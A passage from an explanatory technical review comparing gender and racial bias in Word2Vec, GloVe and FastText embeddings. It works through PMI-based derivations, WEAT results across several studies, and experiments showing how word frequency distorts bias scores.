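Settings do not explain all the differences between the methods. SGNS still answered about 64% of the grammatical analogies correctly, eleven percentage points more than the PMI grid, and GloVe remained behind on similarity after tuning. Levy and colleagues warn that other tasks and texts could lead to other conclusions. Their study shows that it is easy to mistake an effect of settings for an effect of the method, but because they measured only accuracy, it does not show how much either affects social bias.

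### One stereotype in four formulas

The formulas allow a more direct prediction about bias. The prediction uses the product of "nurse" with "he" minus its product with "she", so a negative number means that "nurse" leans towards "she". It also assumes that all the methods count pairs in the same way, although in practice they weight distant words differently.

The difference is 0 − 2.30 = −2.30 under PMI and log 20 − log 60 = −1.10 under plain log counts. These results differ by 1.20, which is log(10,000/3,000), because PMI corrects for "he" being more common than "she" and plain log counts do not.

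Word2Vec's smoothed noise distribution corrects for three quarters of the log difference in word frequency, so skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS) should give −1.10 − 0.90 = −2.00. FastText draws noise words in proportion to the square root of their frequency, which corrects for half of the difference and gives −1.10 − 0.60 = −1.70.

GloVe has no fixed answer. Its equation for the difference is

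v_nurse · (u_he − u_she) = log 20 − log 60 − (b_he − b_she)

where b_he and b_she are the offset terms of the two pronouns. If the offsets are equal, the result is −1.10. If they differ by the full 1.20, it is −2.30, and if they absorb three quarters of the frequency gap, GloVe agrees with SGNS at −2.00. Since trained offsets come to follow log frequency closely, the true value probably lies nearer to −2.30 than to −1.10.

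A second occupation shows what these differences do and do not affect. Suppose that "engineer" forms 100 pairs with "he" and 10 with "she":

| What the method fits | "nurse" | "engineer" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI (GloVe, if its offsets absorb the whole frequency gap) | −2.30 | 1.10 | 3.40 |
| SGNS with the 3/4 power | −2.00 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| FastText with the square root | −1.70 | 1.70 | 3.40 |
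| Log counts (GloVe, if the pronouns' offsets are equal) | −1.10 | 2.30 | 3.40 |

The gap between the two occupations is the same in every row because the correction depends only on the pronouns. Choosing a different method would shift every occupation's score by the same amount, without changing their order or spacing. If bias tests were computed from these products, WEAT would give the same effect size for all the methods, because the shift changes neither the gap between the groups nor the spread of the scores.

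Measures that judge one word at a time are more sensitive to the choice between log counts and PMI. An occupation with 20 "he" pairs and 10 "she" pairs would score 0.69 (leaning male) under log counts and −0.51 (leaning female) under PMI, even though both embeddings fit the same text perfectly.

Two details of Word2Vec complicate the value of −2.00. First, Google's software deletes frequent words from the real pairs but draws noise words by their counts in the full text. If the published subsampling formula removes some occurrences of both pronouns, "he" loses a larger share of its real pairs than "she" does, and the value falls to about −2.60. Second, the value depends on which word is the centre word. In the formula in Levy and colleagues, the 3/4 power applies only to context words, and the effect of subsampling cancels for centre words. With "he" and "she" as the centre words and "nurse"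 as the context word, the difference is therefore −2.30 for both SGNS and FastText. This case is arguably more relevant, since the published vectors for "he" and "she" are their centre-word vectors.

### What limited dimensions change

Short vectors cannot reproduce every count, so both SGNS and GloVe make some errors. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* describes both as weighted low-rank fits, which count some errors more heavily than others, though the two methods use very different weights.

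Near the optimum, SGNS penalizes a small error in proportion to ab/(a + b), where a is the number of real pairs and b the number of noise pairs. For "nurse" and "he", with 20 real pairs and 100 noise pairs, this is 17. For a pair that occurs 10,000 times, also exactly as often as chance predicts, it is 8,333, or 500 times as much. GloVe's weight rises only 3.3 times, from 0.30 for a count of 20 to 1 for a count of 10,000. Subsampling narrows the contrast, but GloVe still gives rare pairs more weight relative to common ones than SGNS does. The two methods can therefore distort the same stereotype differently when trained on the same text, even if their unconstrained targets agree.

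Which approximation SGNS settles on was unclear for a decade. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved the problem for a close relative of the method. They gave each word one vector instead of two, replaced the loss function with a polynomial that matches it for small dot products, and chose weights that make all errors equally costly. With these changes, training becomes a standard factorisation with a known solution. The grid it approximates has the entries

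M = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1)

where r is the actual count of a pair divided by its chance count. PMI is log r, so the two nearly agree when r is close to 1. But M always stays between −2 and 2. For "nurse" and "she", r is 10, the PMI is 2.30 and M is 1.64. A pair that never occurs gets −2 instead of minus infinity, so a least-squares fit does not spend most of its effort on missing pairs.

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per vector:

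| Vectors | Word2Vec analogies |
|---|---|
| SGNS | 68.0% |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% |
| Direct factorisation of M | 66.3% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI, negative cells set to zero | 50.6% |
| Direct factorisation of PMI | 8.4% |

The result about PMI correctly identifies the target that SGNS would reach without a limit on vector length, but it predicts little on its own. As the last row shows, the closest least-squares approximation to that target is almost useless for analogies.

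In the simplified model, training picks up one broad pattern of co-occurrence at a time, starting with the strongest. The first three patterns that both this model and SGNS learned from Wikipedia corresponded to people's names, government and geography. By the hundredth pattern, the words had no obvious theme. Karkada and colleagues found that a contrast such as "man" minus "woman" typically combines a few of the strong patterns with a lot of noise from weaker ones, rather than having a pattern of its own. As the model adds patterns, the contrast first becomes clearer and then noisier.

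Longer vectors and longer training both add patterns to an embedding, so they may affect how cleanly it represents gender, even when the text and the method stay the same. Karkada and colleagues did not test this on stereotypes or compare their model with GloVe.

### From dot products to bias scores

The formulas so far describe the product of a word vector and a context vector, but bias measures such as WEAT and the gender direction compare word vectors with each other, usually by cosine. Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that SGNS gives similar words a large dot product, so the predictions for "nurse" do not necessarily hold for bias scores.

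Ethayarajh and colleagues bridge the gap with two assumptions: that the vectors reproduce the grid exactly, and that every context vector is the same multiple of the corresponding word vector. Under these assumptions, the RIPA of a word w on the line between x and y is

RIPA(w) = K × log [P(w | x) / P(w | y)]

where K depends on x and y but not on w. With "he" as x and "she" as y, the shares for "nurse" are 20/10,000 and 60/3,000, and the logarithm of their ratio is again −2.30. The formula for GloVe contains the offset terms as well, and matches the one for SGNS if the offsets equal the log counts. *Transparent Semantic Spaces* (2025) also treats bias in GloVe and Word2Vec with a single definition, as a ratio of co-occurrence quantities.

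Cosine similarity reintroduces the effect of word frequency because it divides by vector length, and the squared length of a word's vector grows roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency. The more common "he" therefore has a longer vector than "she". If a neutral word has equal, positive dot products with the two, its cosine with "he" is smaller, and the word appears to lean female. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, WEAT treats such a word as neutral only if the two gendered words are equally common. The problem affects both SGNS and GloVe.

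They then used RIPA to ask whether SGNS exaggerates the associations in its training text. They trained it on Wikipedia and computed two scores for each word, averaged over ten pairs such as "she–he" and "mother–father". One was the word's actual RIPA in the vectors. The other was the RIPA that the formula predicts from the text. The table shows the average distance from zero:

| Words | Number | Predicted from the text | In the vectors |
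|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Other frequent words, chosen at random | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

SGNS left the average gender bias of ordinary words unchanged and nearly doubled that of stereotyped ones. "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative means female. Some words moved in the male direction instead, with "doctor" going from −0.135 to −0.059 and "architect" from −0.063 to 0.162.

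Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to second-order association. When short vectors cannot reproduce every count, words with similar contexts end up closer together than their direct co-occurrences justify. Research on analogies supports the idea that gender contrasts do not depend on direct pairings. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that analogies such as "man–woman" and "king–queen" survive after researchers remove every co-occurrence of those pairs from the training data, and its mathematical model of word statistics reproduces this result.

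The experiment is good evidence that the vectors do not simply copy the text, but the size of the amplification is less certain. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimated two constants in their formula. Wrong values would rescale the predicted scores of all three groups by about the same factor, so they could not explain why only two groups showed amplification. The choice of words is a more serious concern. The stereotyped words come from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated with the Google News vectors, so a word was usually included because Word2Vec had already given it a strong gender association. The list therefore tends to include the words whose associations Word2Vec exaggerates most. The experiment also tested only SGNS, so it does not show whether GloVe or FastText would amplify the same stereotypes more or less.

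## Do the methods differ in bias when trained on the same text?

Researchers have to train Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText on the same text to find out whether GloVe or FastText encodes stereotypes more strongly than Word2Vec, because the text alone can change a bias score a great deal. Lauscher and Glavaš compared GloVe vectors trained on three kinds of text. The WEAT effect size for the association of male names with career words and female names with family words was 1.9 for web pages, 1.8 for Wikipedia and 1.2 for tweets.

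Training on the same text still does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because each program has its own default settings. Unless researchers match those settings, they are comparing the methods as people usually run them.

The formulas for SGNS, GloVe and FastText suggest that the differences in bias should be small, but they do not cover CBOW, the version of Word2Vec that Lauscher and Glavaš tested.

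### Ten tests on English Wikipedia

Lauscher and Glavaš ran all ten of the original WEAT tests on CBOW, GloVe and FastText vectors from English Wikipedia. The table gives the effect sizes, with a dagger for each result that they list as not significant at the 5% level:

| Target words | Attribute words | CBOW | GloVe | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names | career, family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
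| Mathematics and arts | male, female | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Science and arts | male, female | 0.39† | 1.28† | 1.30 |
| European-American and African-American names, test 3 | pleasant, unpleasant | −0.28† | 1.16 | −0.09† |
| The same, test 4 | pleasant, unpleasant | −0.35† | 1.36 | −0.17† |
| The same, test 5 | pleasant, unpleasant | −0.36† | 1.40 | −0.18† |
| Older and younger people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 0.09† | 1.17 | −0.61† |
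| Flowers and insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| Instruments and weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Physical and mental illness | long-term, short-term | 1.55 | 1.35 | 1.72 |

The methods differ far more in racial bias than in gender bias. Their scores differ by at most 0.08 on career and family and 0.14 on mathematics and arts, but by 1.44 to 1.76 on the three tests of African-American names. In GloVe, European-American names are much more strongly associated with pleasant words than African-American names are. In CBOW and FastText, the difference is slightly reversed and not significant. The three tests share some words, so they are not three independent confirmations of the result.

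The test of older and younger people's names produces the same split, with a high score for GloVe and no significant effect for the other two. All three methods score high on the career test, which also uses names, so the use of names alone doesn't explain the split. But the career test uses common first names such as "John" and "Lisa", and bias scores can depend on word frequency, as Valentini and colleagues found for GloVe and SGNS in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*.

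FastText has the highest bias score on all three gender tests, although its lead is usually small. The career scores are all close to the maximum of 2, where the scale compresses differences. They correspond to a distance between the two groups of names of about 3.6 within-group standard deviations for GloVe, 3.9 for CBOW and 4.5 for FastText. These distances differ more than the scores do, but with only eight names in each group, one or two unusual names could account for that.

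The dagger beside GloVe's science score is almost certainly a misprint. Lauscher and Glavaš write that GloVe is biased according to all ten tests, and another table in their paper lists the result, rounded to 1.3, as significant. A follow-up paper, *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing* (Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019), also gives 1.28 for GloVe on Wikipedia and lists it as significant. The follow-up reports many other scores for this test, from vectors before and after attempts to remove the bias. All the positive scores up to 0.83 are non-significant, and all those from 0.95 upwards are significant.

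CBOW's low score is uncertain. In the follow-up, CBOW vectors from Wikipedia score 0.81 on science and arts instead of 0.39, while the FastText score is identical and the GloVe score is the same to two decimals. Lauscher and colleagues do not explain the change. An effect size of 0.81 is large by psychologists' usual labels, and it misses significance mainly because the test has only eight science words and eight arts words. CBOW's result is therefore weaker than the other two, but it does not show that CBOW has no gender bias. Neither paper tested whether CBOW's score differs significantly from those of the other methods.

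Lauscher and Glavaš also tried Dict2Vec, which trains on Wikipedia together with dictionary definitions. It scored 1.48 on mathematics and arts, higher than any of the other three methods, although they had expected dictionaries to be more objective than an encyclopedia. They suggest that the definitions spread existing stereotypes to related words. For example, if the text associates "algebra" with men, training on definitions could extend that association to the words used to define it.

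Changing the text or the language changed some of the gender scores much more than changing the method did. GloVe vectors from tweets showed no significant association of mathematics or science with men. Across FastText vectors from seven Wikipedias, the career result varied little, from 1.59 in German to 1.87 in Russian, but mathematics and arts ranged from −0.88 in Turkish to 1.47 in Spanish, and science and arts from 0.05 in German to 1.72 in Turkish. The Turkish vectors therefore associate science with men and mathematics with women, relative to the arts. With such short word lists, the result of one test is a poor guide to the result of another, even when both seem to concern the same stereotype.

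### The subword explanation

FastText showed significant bias on fewer tests than GloVe, and Lauscher and Glavaš suggest this is because FastText uses subwords. A FastText vector depends partly on spelling, so it might depend less on the word co-occurrences that reflect stereotypes.

Their own results fit this explanation poorly. If spelling diluted stereotypes in general, FastText should score lower on gender too, but it scores highest of the three methods on all six tests that do not compare names by race or age. CBOW, which has no subwords, also shows no significant bias on the four tests where FastText shows none.

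A narrower version of the idea may hold for rare words, because shared pieces affect them most. "Jamel", one of the African-American names in the tests, shares several pieces with "camel" and "caramel", so sentences about camels could obscure the associations FastText learns from sentences about people called Jamel. This could explain why FastText scores near zero on rare names and high on everything else, but not why CBOW's results are similar. Lauscher and Glavaš did not train FastText both with and without n-grams, which would have tested the idea.

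### A smaller sample of Wikipedia

Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, offer a partial check. They took a sample of 46 million tokens from English Wikipedia, trained CBOW, GloVe and FastText on it three times each, and reported the highest and lowest WEAT score for each method:

| Test | CBOW | GloVe | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.75 to 1.77 | 1.74 to 1.80 | 1.893 to 1.895 |
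| Mathematics and arts | 0.25 to 0.49 | 1.10 to 1.16 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Science and arts | 0.29 to 0.42 | 1.22 to 1.28 | 1.08 to 1.09 |
| European-American and African-American names | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.39 to 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.36 |
| Younger and older people's names | −0.04 to 0.06 | 0.87 to 1.16 | 0.80 to 0.83 |

(Borah and colleagues label the attributes in the first test "pleasant vs unpleasant", but the published results they print beside it, 1.81 for GloVe and 0.72 for people, are those of the career and family test.)

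As with the full Wikipedia, all three methods score close to the ceiling on career and family, and CBOW has the lowest score on science and arts. CBOW's highest score in three runs is 0.66 below FastText's lowest, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gap.

GloVe no longer stands out on African-American names, and CBOW has the highest score, so GloVe's high scores on the full Wikipedia are not a fixed property of the method. GloVe also now scores higher than FastText on mathematics and arts, reversing their earlier order. On mental and physical illness, FastText's score changes sign, from 1.72 in the earlier study to about −0.94 here, while the scores for the other two methods stay positive.

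The text processing makes the gender results hard to compare with other studies. Borah and colleagues deleted stop words, the very common words that carry little meaning, using the standard list from the NLTK software library. That list includes "he", "him", "his", "she", "her" and "hers". The original mathematics and science tests use these six pronouns as attribute words, so if Borah and colleagues kept the original lists, three of the eight male words and three of the eight female words had no vectors. The deletion also removed the pronouns from every context window, so "nurse" could acquire a gender association only by appearing near words such as "woman" and "mother" or by sharing contexts with them.

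### Measures that rank the methods differently

All these comparisons depend on WEAT, and other measures can reverse the order. Lauscher and colleagues applied five measures to the same Wikipedia vectors, using the science and arts test:

| Measure | Sign of more bias | CBOW | GloVe | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT effect size | higher | 0.81 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| Embedding Coherence Test | lower | −0.24 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
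| Bias Analogy Test | higher | 45.6% | 36.3% | 41.0% |
| Clustering accuracy | higher | 90.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Classification accuracy | higher | 93.4% | 100% | 100% |

CBOW is the least biased method according to WEAT and the most biased according to the Embedding Coherence Test and the Bias Analogy Test. Lauscher and colleagues conclude that the tests capture different aspects of bias and that researchers need several of them.

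The measures disagree partly because of how they are calculated. This version of the Embedding Coherence Test ranks 16 gendered words by their similarity to the science words and again by their similarity to the arts words, then correlates the two rankings. CBOW's negative correlation means the gendered words closest to science tend to be furthest from the arts. But the calculation ignores which of the 16 words are male. If "grandfather" and "grandmother" were both close to the arts while "his" and "hers" were both close to science, the correlation would be low without any difference between the genders, and WEAT would not count that pattern as bias.

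The Bias Analogy Test used here forms queries such as "science" minus "poetry" plus "she", and counts how often a male word is closer to the result than a female word other than "she". Adding "she" moves the result toward female words, so a score below 50% does not show that an embedding is free of the stereotype. Fersini and colleagues use the same name for a different test, the set of SemBias questions.

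The last two measures test how well an algorithm can tell science words from arts words by their vectors. A good embedding should separate "physics" from "poetry" whether or not it has any gender bias, because the words differ in topic. The two measures are therefore weak evidence about gender bias, although Lauscher and colleagues treat success on them as a sign of implicit bias.

*Did You Just Assume My Vector?* (Bakarov, 2021) concluded that the amount of gender bias does not depend on the training algorithm or the size of the text. It tested pretrained skip-gram vectors from four texts, including Google News and the much smaller British National Corpus, along with GloVe vectors trained on Gigaword and Wikipedia. The three measures were the projection of occupation words onto a gender axis, the difference between their distances to an average male and an average female vector, and WEAT.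 According to WEAT, the vectors from the smallest and largest texts were the least biased. The rankings by occupation score and by WEAT had a correlation of −0.2.

So few embeddings cannot show that the method has no effect, especially when most were trained on different texts. The WEAT ranking may also be reversed. Bakarov reads a higher score as more bias, but defines the score as the probability that a random permutation gives a difference at least as large as the observed one, which falls as bias grows. The study's more useful finding is that no model was clearly the most biased.

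### Skip-gram against CBOW

CBOW has the lowest science score in all the English WEAT comparisons, so the prediction task might matter more than the choice between Word2Vec and FastText. *AraWEAT* (Lauscher, Takieddin and colleagues, 2020) tested published skip-gram and CBOW vectors trained on the same two Arabic texts, Wikipedia and a collection of tweets. The translators gave both the masculine and the feminine form of a word where Arabic has two, so that grammar would not bias the word lists.

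| Test and text | Skip-gram | CBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts, Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics and arts, tweets | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Science and arts, Wikipedia | 0.13 | −0.38 |
| Science and arts, tweets | −0.98 | −0.49 |

None of the eight results for mathematics and science is significant, and neither version scores consistently higher. CBOW's scores are closer to the stereotype than skip-gram's on mathematics in both texts, but on science only for tweets, where both scores are negative. Results on the harmless test of flowers and insects depend more on the text than on the prediction task. Both versions show a significant effect for tweets (1.21 for skip-gram and 1.00 for CBOW), and neither does for Wikipedia (0.27 and 0.43).

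The Arabic results do not support the idea that CBOW generally reduces gender bias. They don't rule it out for English, where the vectors show the stereotype more clearly to begin with. The same study includes FastText vectors, but these were trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and web pages, so they cannot isolate the effect of subwords.

### Tracking gender gaps across the United States

*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods under better-matched settings, but it tests which method's gender scores best follow real differences between places. Friedman and colleagues trained separate embeddings on English tweets from each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. The paper was newly posted online in 2026, but Friedman and colleagues (2019) had already presented it at a workshop on gender bias in language processing,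 and the tweets date from 2018.

They compared skip-gram, CBOW, GloVe and the skip-gram version of FastText, all with a window of ten, vectors of 200 numbers and a minimum of five occurrences per word. For each region, they projected a set of words about one theme onto a line from male to female words and averaged the results. They then measured how closely this average followed a statistic about women in the same region. The table gives R², the share of the variation between regions that the word scores account for, with a minus sign where the relationship is inverse:

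| Statistic and word set | Skip-gram | CBOW | GloVe | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's pay relative to men's; threat words | −0.61 | −0.37 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Share of women among state legislators; crime words | −0.49 | −0.33 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Share of women among mathematics and computing graduates; science and technology words | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The first row means that women earn less relative to men in states where words such as "dangerous" and "scary" lean more female. The direction of each relationship is the same for all four methods. Skip-gram gives the closest fit for pay and legislators, while the methods hardly differ for graduates. In the first two rows, the choice of method also affected the fit more than the choice of bias score did. When Friedman and colleagues kept skip-gram but scored gender in two other ways, R² for pay fell only to 0.52 and 0.49.

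These figures overstate the relationships because Friedman and colleagues chose the words and calculated R² using the same regions. From each themed set, a program kept the words that best fitted the statistic. In their main analysis, which used skip-gram, they reduced this problem by choosing the words on 20% of the regions and averaging over five repetitions, although the R² calculation still included those regions. R² was then 0.51 for pay, 0.42 for legislators and 0.28 for graduates. Random sets of words reached at most 0.08, well below these values, especially the first two.

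The comparison also favours skip-gram. For each of the three statistics, Friedman and colleagues used the word set that had given the strongest result in their main analysis, which used skip-gram. Another method might have done better with a different set. A fairer design would use some regions to choose the word sets for each method and the remaining regions to compare all four methods.

Even a fair version of this comparison would not show which method encodes the most bias. If one method doubled every region's gender score, R² would not change, because it depends only on how closely the scores vary with the statistic. The result is more relevant to researchers who use embeddings to study society. For them, the most informative comparison is between skip-gram and FastText, which differ mainly in FastText's use of subwords. FastText had the lower R² in all three rows. Perhaps subwords shared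 between words blur regional differences in how people use particular words, but the word selection favoured skip-gram, which could produce the same pattern.

Bias scores can be judged against the politics of news outlets as well as against social statistics. For *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* (2022), Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth collected more than 500,000 articles from 47 American outlets and sorted them by political leaning. Because psychologists have found that conservatives report more prejudice than liberals towards groups that challenge traditional values, the researchers expected embeddings trained on conservative outlets to show more social bias. They judged each training method by whether its WEAT scores followed that pattern.

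Word2Vec's scores did not match the expected pattern well, and three newer approaches came closer without matching it fully. One trains vectors so that a second network cannot tell rare words from common ones, and the other two take their vectors from the language model BERT. Spliethöver and colleagues did not test GloVe or FastText, so their results cannot rank the three static methods. The expected pattern is also an indirect standard, since a news outlet's language need not reflect the prejudices that people with similar politics report in surveys. But the experiment shows that when two methods trained on the same text produce different WEAT scores, the difference alone does not show which score represents the text more accurately.

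## How does word frequency distort the bias scores of each method?

Bias tests often compare words that differ greatly in frequency. "He" appears 3.4 times as often as "she" in English Wikipedia, and tests of racial bias can compare common names with rare ones. If a method's word vectors depend partly on frequency, some of what looks like a stereotype is only a difference in counts. Researchers can check for this by scrambling a text so that no real associations remain, retraining the vectors and measuring whether any bias is left.

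### Gender bias in a scrambled Wikipedia

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and colleagues tested how gender scores vary with word frequency in SGNS and GloVe. They calculated each word's score as its average cosine similarity with eight female words, such as "she", "her" and "woman", minus its average with eight male words, so a positive score means the word leans female. They then sorted the vocabulary into frequency bands and divided each band's mean score by the standard deviation of its scores to measure how far the band as a whole leans.

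In published GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword, words' gender lean changed steadily with frequency. The 3,000 or so most frequent words leaned strongly male, while rarer words leaned female, with medium to large effects. In the Google News Word2Vec vectors, the top 100 words leaned strongly male and rarer words slightly female. Frequent words also leaned male in GloVe and Word2Vec vectors trained on the 2021 English Wikipedia with default settings.

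This could reflect the text itself, if passages about men contain more of the common words. To test this, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words in the Wikipedia text. In the shuffled text, "war" occurs as often as before, but its neighbours are random, so it appears near "he" only because "he" is common. They made five shuffled versions, trained embeddings on each, and averaged each word's five scores.

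The bias scores persisted after scrambling had removed all stereotypes, so stereotypes cannot have produced them. In both GloVe and SGNS, more frequent words leaned further towards male, and the effects were large for words with more than about 10,000 occurrences. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in SGNS.

Valentini and colleagues suggest that the vectors encode frequency as well as meaning, so the scores reflect the difference in frequency between the male and female words. The eight male words occur 24.8 million times in the Wikipedia text and the eight female words 8.4 million times. The score averages over words, not occurrences, so a single rare word can affect it a lot. "Hers" occurs 5,706 times, while "him" occurs 1.8 million times. By geometric mean, which suits quantities that differ by large factors, the male words are 3.1 times as frequent as the female ones.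 Without "hers" and "him", they are only 1.6 times as frequent.

Vector length is an unlikely cause. Ethayarajh and colleagues identified a distortion from vector length that would normally make neutral words lean female when "he" is more common than "she". In the scrambled text, however, frequent words leaned male, so the directions of the vectors must depend on frequency too. Ethayarajh and colleagues also thought the problem often goes unnoticed for gender because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. In Wikipedia, "boy" and "girl" are roughly equal in frequency, but "he" and "she" are not.

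GloVe skips word pairs that never occur together, which may help explain why its rare words lean towards the rarer gender words. For a word that occurs 200 times in a text of 1.7 billion words, with a window of ten and ignoring sentence boundaries, the distance-weighted count expected by chance is about 8 with "he" and 0.004 with "hers". The smallest nonzero count GloVe can record for a pair is 0.1, which is 25 times the chance value for "hers". Most rare words never appear near "hers" and are skipped, while each of the few that do looks strongly associated with it. Each of these pairs carries little weight in training, and neither SGNS nor FastText skips missing pairs in this way, so this is at most part of the explanation.

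### A measure in which frequency cancels

For comparison, Valentini and colleagues scored the same words directly from the co-occurrence counts. They used a measure from Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*. It takes the PMI of a word x with a list of female words A and subtracts its PMI with a list of male words B:

bias(x) = PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

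P(x | A) is the proportion of words in the female words' contexts that are x. PMI(x, A) is the logarithm of P(x | A) / P(x), and PMI(x, B) has the same denominator, so the frequency of x cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Using proportions instead of raw counts also corrects for the male words being more common.

The score is easy to interpret. In a 2014 copy of Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.32, and the exponential of that is 3.73. "Nurse" was therefore 3.73 times as likely to appear in the context of a female word as in the context of a male word. The measure also comes with an approximate 95% confidence interval:

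bias(x) ± 1.96 √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of times x appears near the female and male words. With 60 female and 20 male pairs, the margin is 0.51 in either direction, so even a ratio of 10 could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 17. The formula treats the pairs as independent. In real text they come in clusters, since one article about a nurse may supply dozens, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

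On the 2021 Wikipedia text, this measure leaned only slightly towards male in every frequency band. The same lean appeared in the scrambled text, so the measure is not perfectly neutral either. Scores for rare words also varied more, because PMI is noisy when counts are small.

The simpler PMI-based measure performs about as well as SGNS and GloVe on familiar tests. Valentini and colleagues compared gender scores for occupations with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. The correlation was 0.69 for the PMI-based measure and 0.71 for both SGNS and GloVe. For names that both men and women use, the correlation was 0.78 for the PMI-based measure and 0.75 for the other two.

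But the PMI-based score captures only first-order association, so it can miss a stereotype that a text expresses through synonyms or similar contexts. It also measures the text, not the embedding, so anyone who wants to know whether a particular set of vectors is biased still has to examine the vectors. The score can then serve as a baseline for what the text contains.

### Does FastText have the same problem?

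Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, repeated the scrambling experiment with FastText included, this time measuring general similarity without any gender words. For each combination of frequency bands, they averaged the cosine similarities of 500 random word pairs. All pairs in a scrambled text are equally unrelated, so every combination should have the same average.

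Word frequency distorted similarity in all three methods. Words with around 10,000 or more occurrences were highly similar to each other in SGNS, GloVe and FastText, and similarity fell in different ways for other combinations of frequencies. The distortion also appeared in the original text, where GloVe differed from the other two in that words of about the same frequency were fairly similar to each other, whether common or rare, and words of very different frequencies were not.

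The theory behind SGNS does not predict this. In a scrambled text the PMI of every pair is close to zero, so the ideal dot product of a word vector with a given context vector is the same for every word. With unlimited data and training, all the word vectors would point the same way. But a rare word has few random neighbours to average over, so its vector is noisier than a frequent word's. Valentini and colleagues found that the vectors of rare words were indeed more spread out. The two directions along which the vectors varied most separated words by frequency, even more clearly in the scrambled text than in the original.

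After one pass through the scrambled text, the SGNS vectors for rare words were still fairly similar to each other, probably because they had hardly moved from their starting positions. Further passes made frequency more prominent in the vectors.

To see whether better settings would remove the effect, Valentini and colleagues trained 78 models on the scrambled text, 6 with GloVe and 36 each with SGNS and FastText. For all three methods, they varied the window size (2, 5 or 10) and whether the context vectors were added to the word vectors. For SGNS and FastText, they also varied the number of noise words (1, 5 or 15) and the power to which word frequencies were raised in the noise distribution (3/4 or 1). They then measured how far the average cosine for each combination of word frequencies strayed from the overall average.

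Similarity depended on frequency in all 78 versions, and no setting made a significant difference to cosine similarity. The smoothed noise distribution cannot be the cause, because the effect also appeared with an exponent of 1. When the researchers measured similarity by straight-line distance instead, adding the context vectors strengthened the dependence. They did not vary the length of the vectors or the subsampling threshold, or try the square root that the original FastText uses for its noise words, so those choices might still matter.

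### Removing sentences with "he"

The scrambling experiments show that frequency affects the vectors, but not how much it could change a bias score in ordinary text. To test that, Valentini and colleagues deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia, reducing the word's count from about 12 million to 1 million, then 100,000, then 10,000. The count of "she" barely changed. At each stage they trained all three methods and scored 4,384 words by their cosine with "she" minus their cosine with "he".

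Random deletion leaves the mix of words around "he" the same on average. "War" makes up about the same share of the neighbours of "he" at every stage, so a measure of stereotypes should hardly change. Instead, the scores moved, and each method responded differently as "he" became rarer:

| Method | Frequent words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| SGNS | became more female | hardly changed |
| FastText | became more female | became more female |
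| GloVe | became more female | became more male |

GloVe was the most sensitive to word frequency. Its frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun, "he" or "she", was more common, and its rare words moved towards the other. The shift was large enough to reverse the order of individual words' bias scores. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as female, more so than "hostess", as did neutral words such as "new" and "art". "Lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". Words that are gendered by definition, such as "grandpa", moved in the same way as stereotyped words such as "beauty".

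In FastText, bias scores shifted in the same direction across the whole vocabulary. When "he" was rare enough, all frequency bands leaned female. A researcher who looked up only one occupation would find a strong female bias without noticing that the rest of the vocabulary had it too.

A shift that affects both groups of target words equally cancels out in WEAT, so WEAT is less vulnerable to the FastText pattern than a single word's score is. WEAT is still vulnerable to the GloVe pattern if one target group is more frequent than the other, because the two groups then move in opposite directions. SGNS is in between, because its shift matters if one group consists of very frequent words and the other does not.

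One weakness of the experiment is that deleting a sentence with "he" often removes "his" or "him" as well, so the other words in the sentence lose those male contexts too. "War" may have lost some of its real second-order association with men this way. That could account for part of the shift towards female, but it cannot explain why rare words in GloVe became more male, and it does not apply to the scrambled text.

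Valentini and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping "he" and cutting "she" to 10,000 occurrences. GloVe again had the strongest distortion, with frequent words moving towards "he" and rare ones towards "she", and SGNS scores again shifted mainly for frequent words. FastText behaved differently this time. The researchers say they have no hypothesis about why, so the FastText pattern in the table may not hold generally.

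The researchers also tested word pairs unrelated to gender. They deleted or duplicated sentences to change how often "european" appeared relative to "african", and "poor" relative to "rich". Each method's scores moved in much the same way as they had for "he" and "she".

### Are most common words really male?

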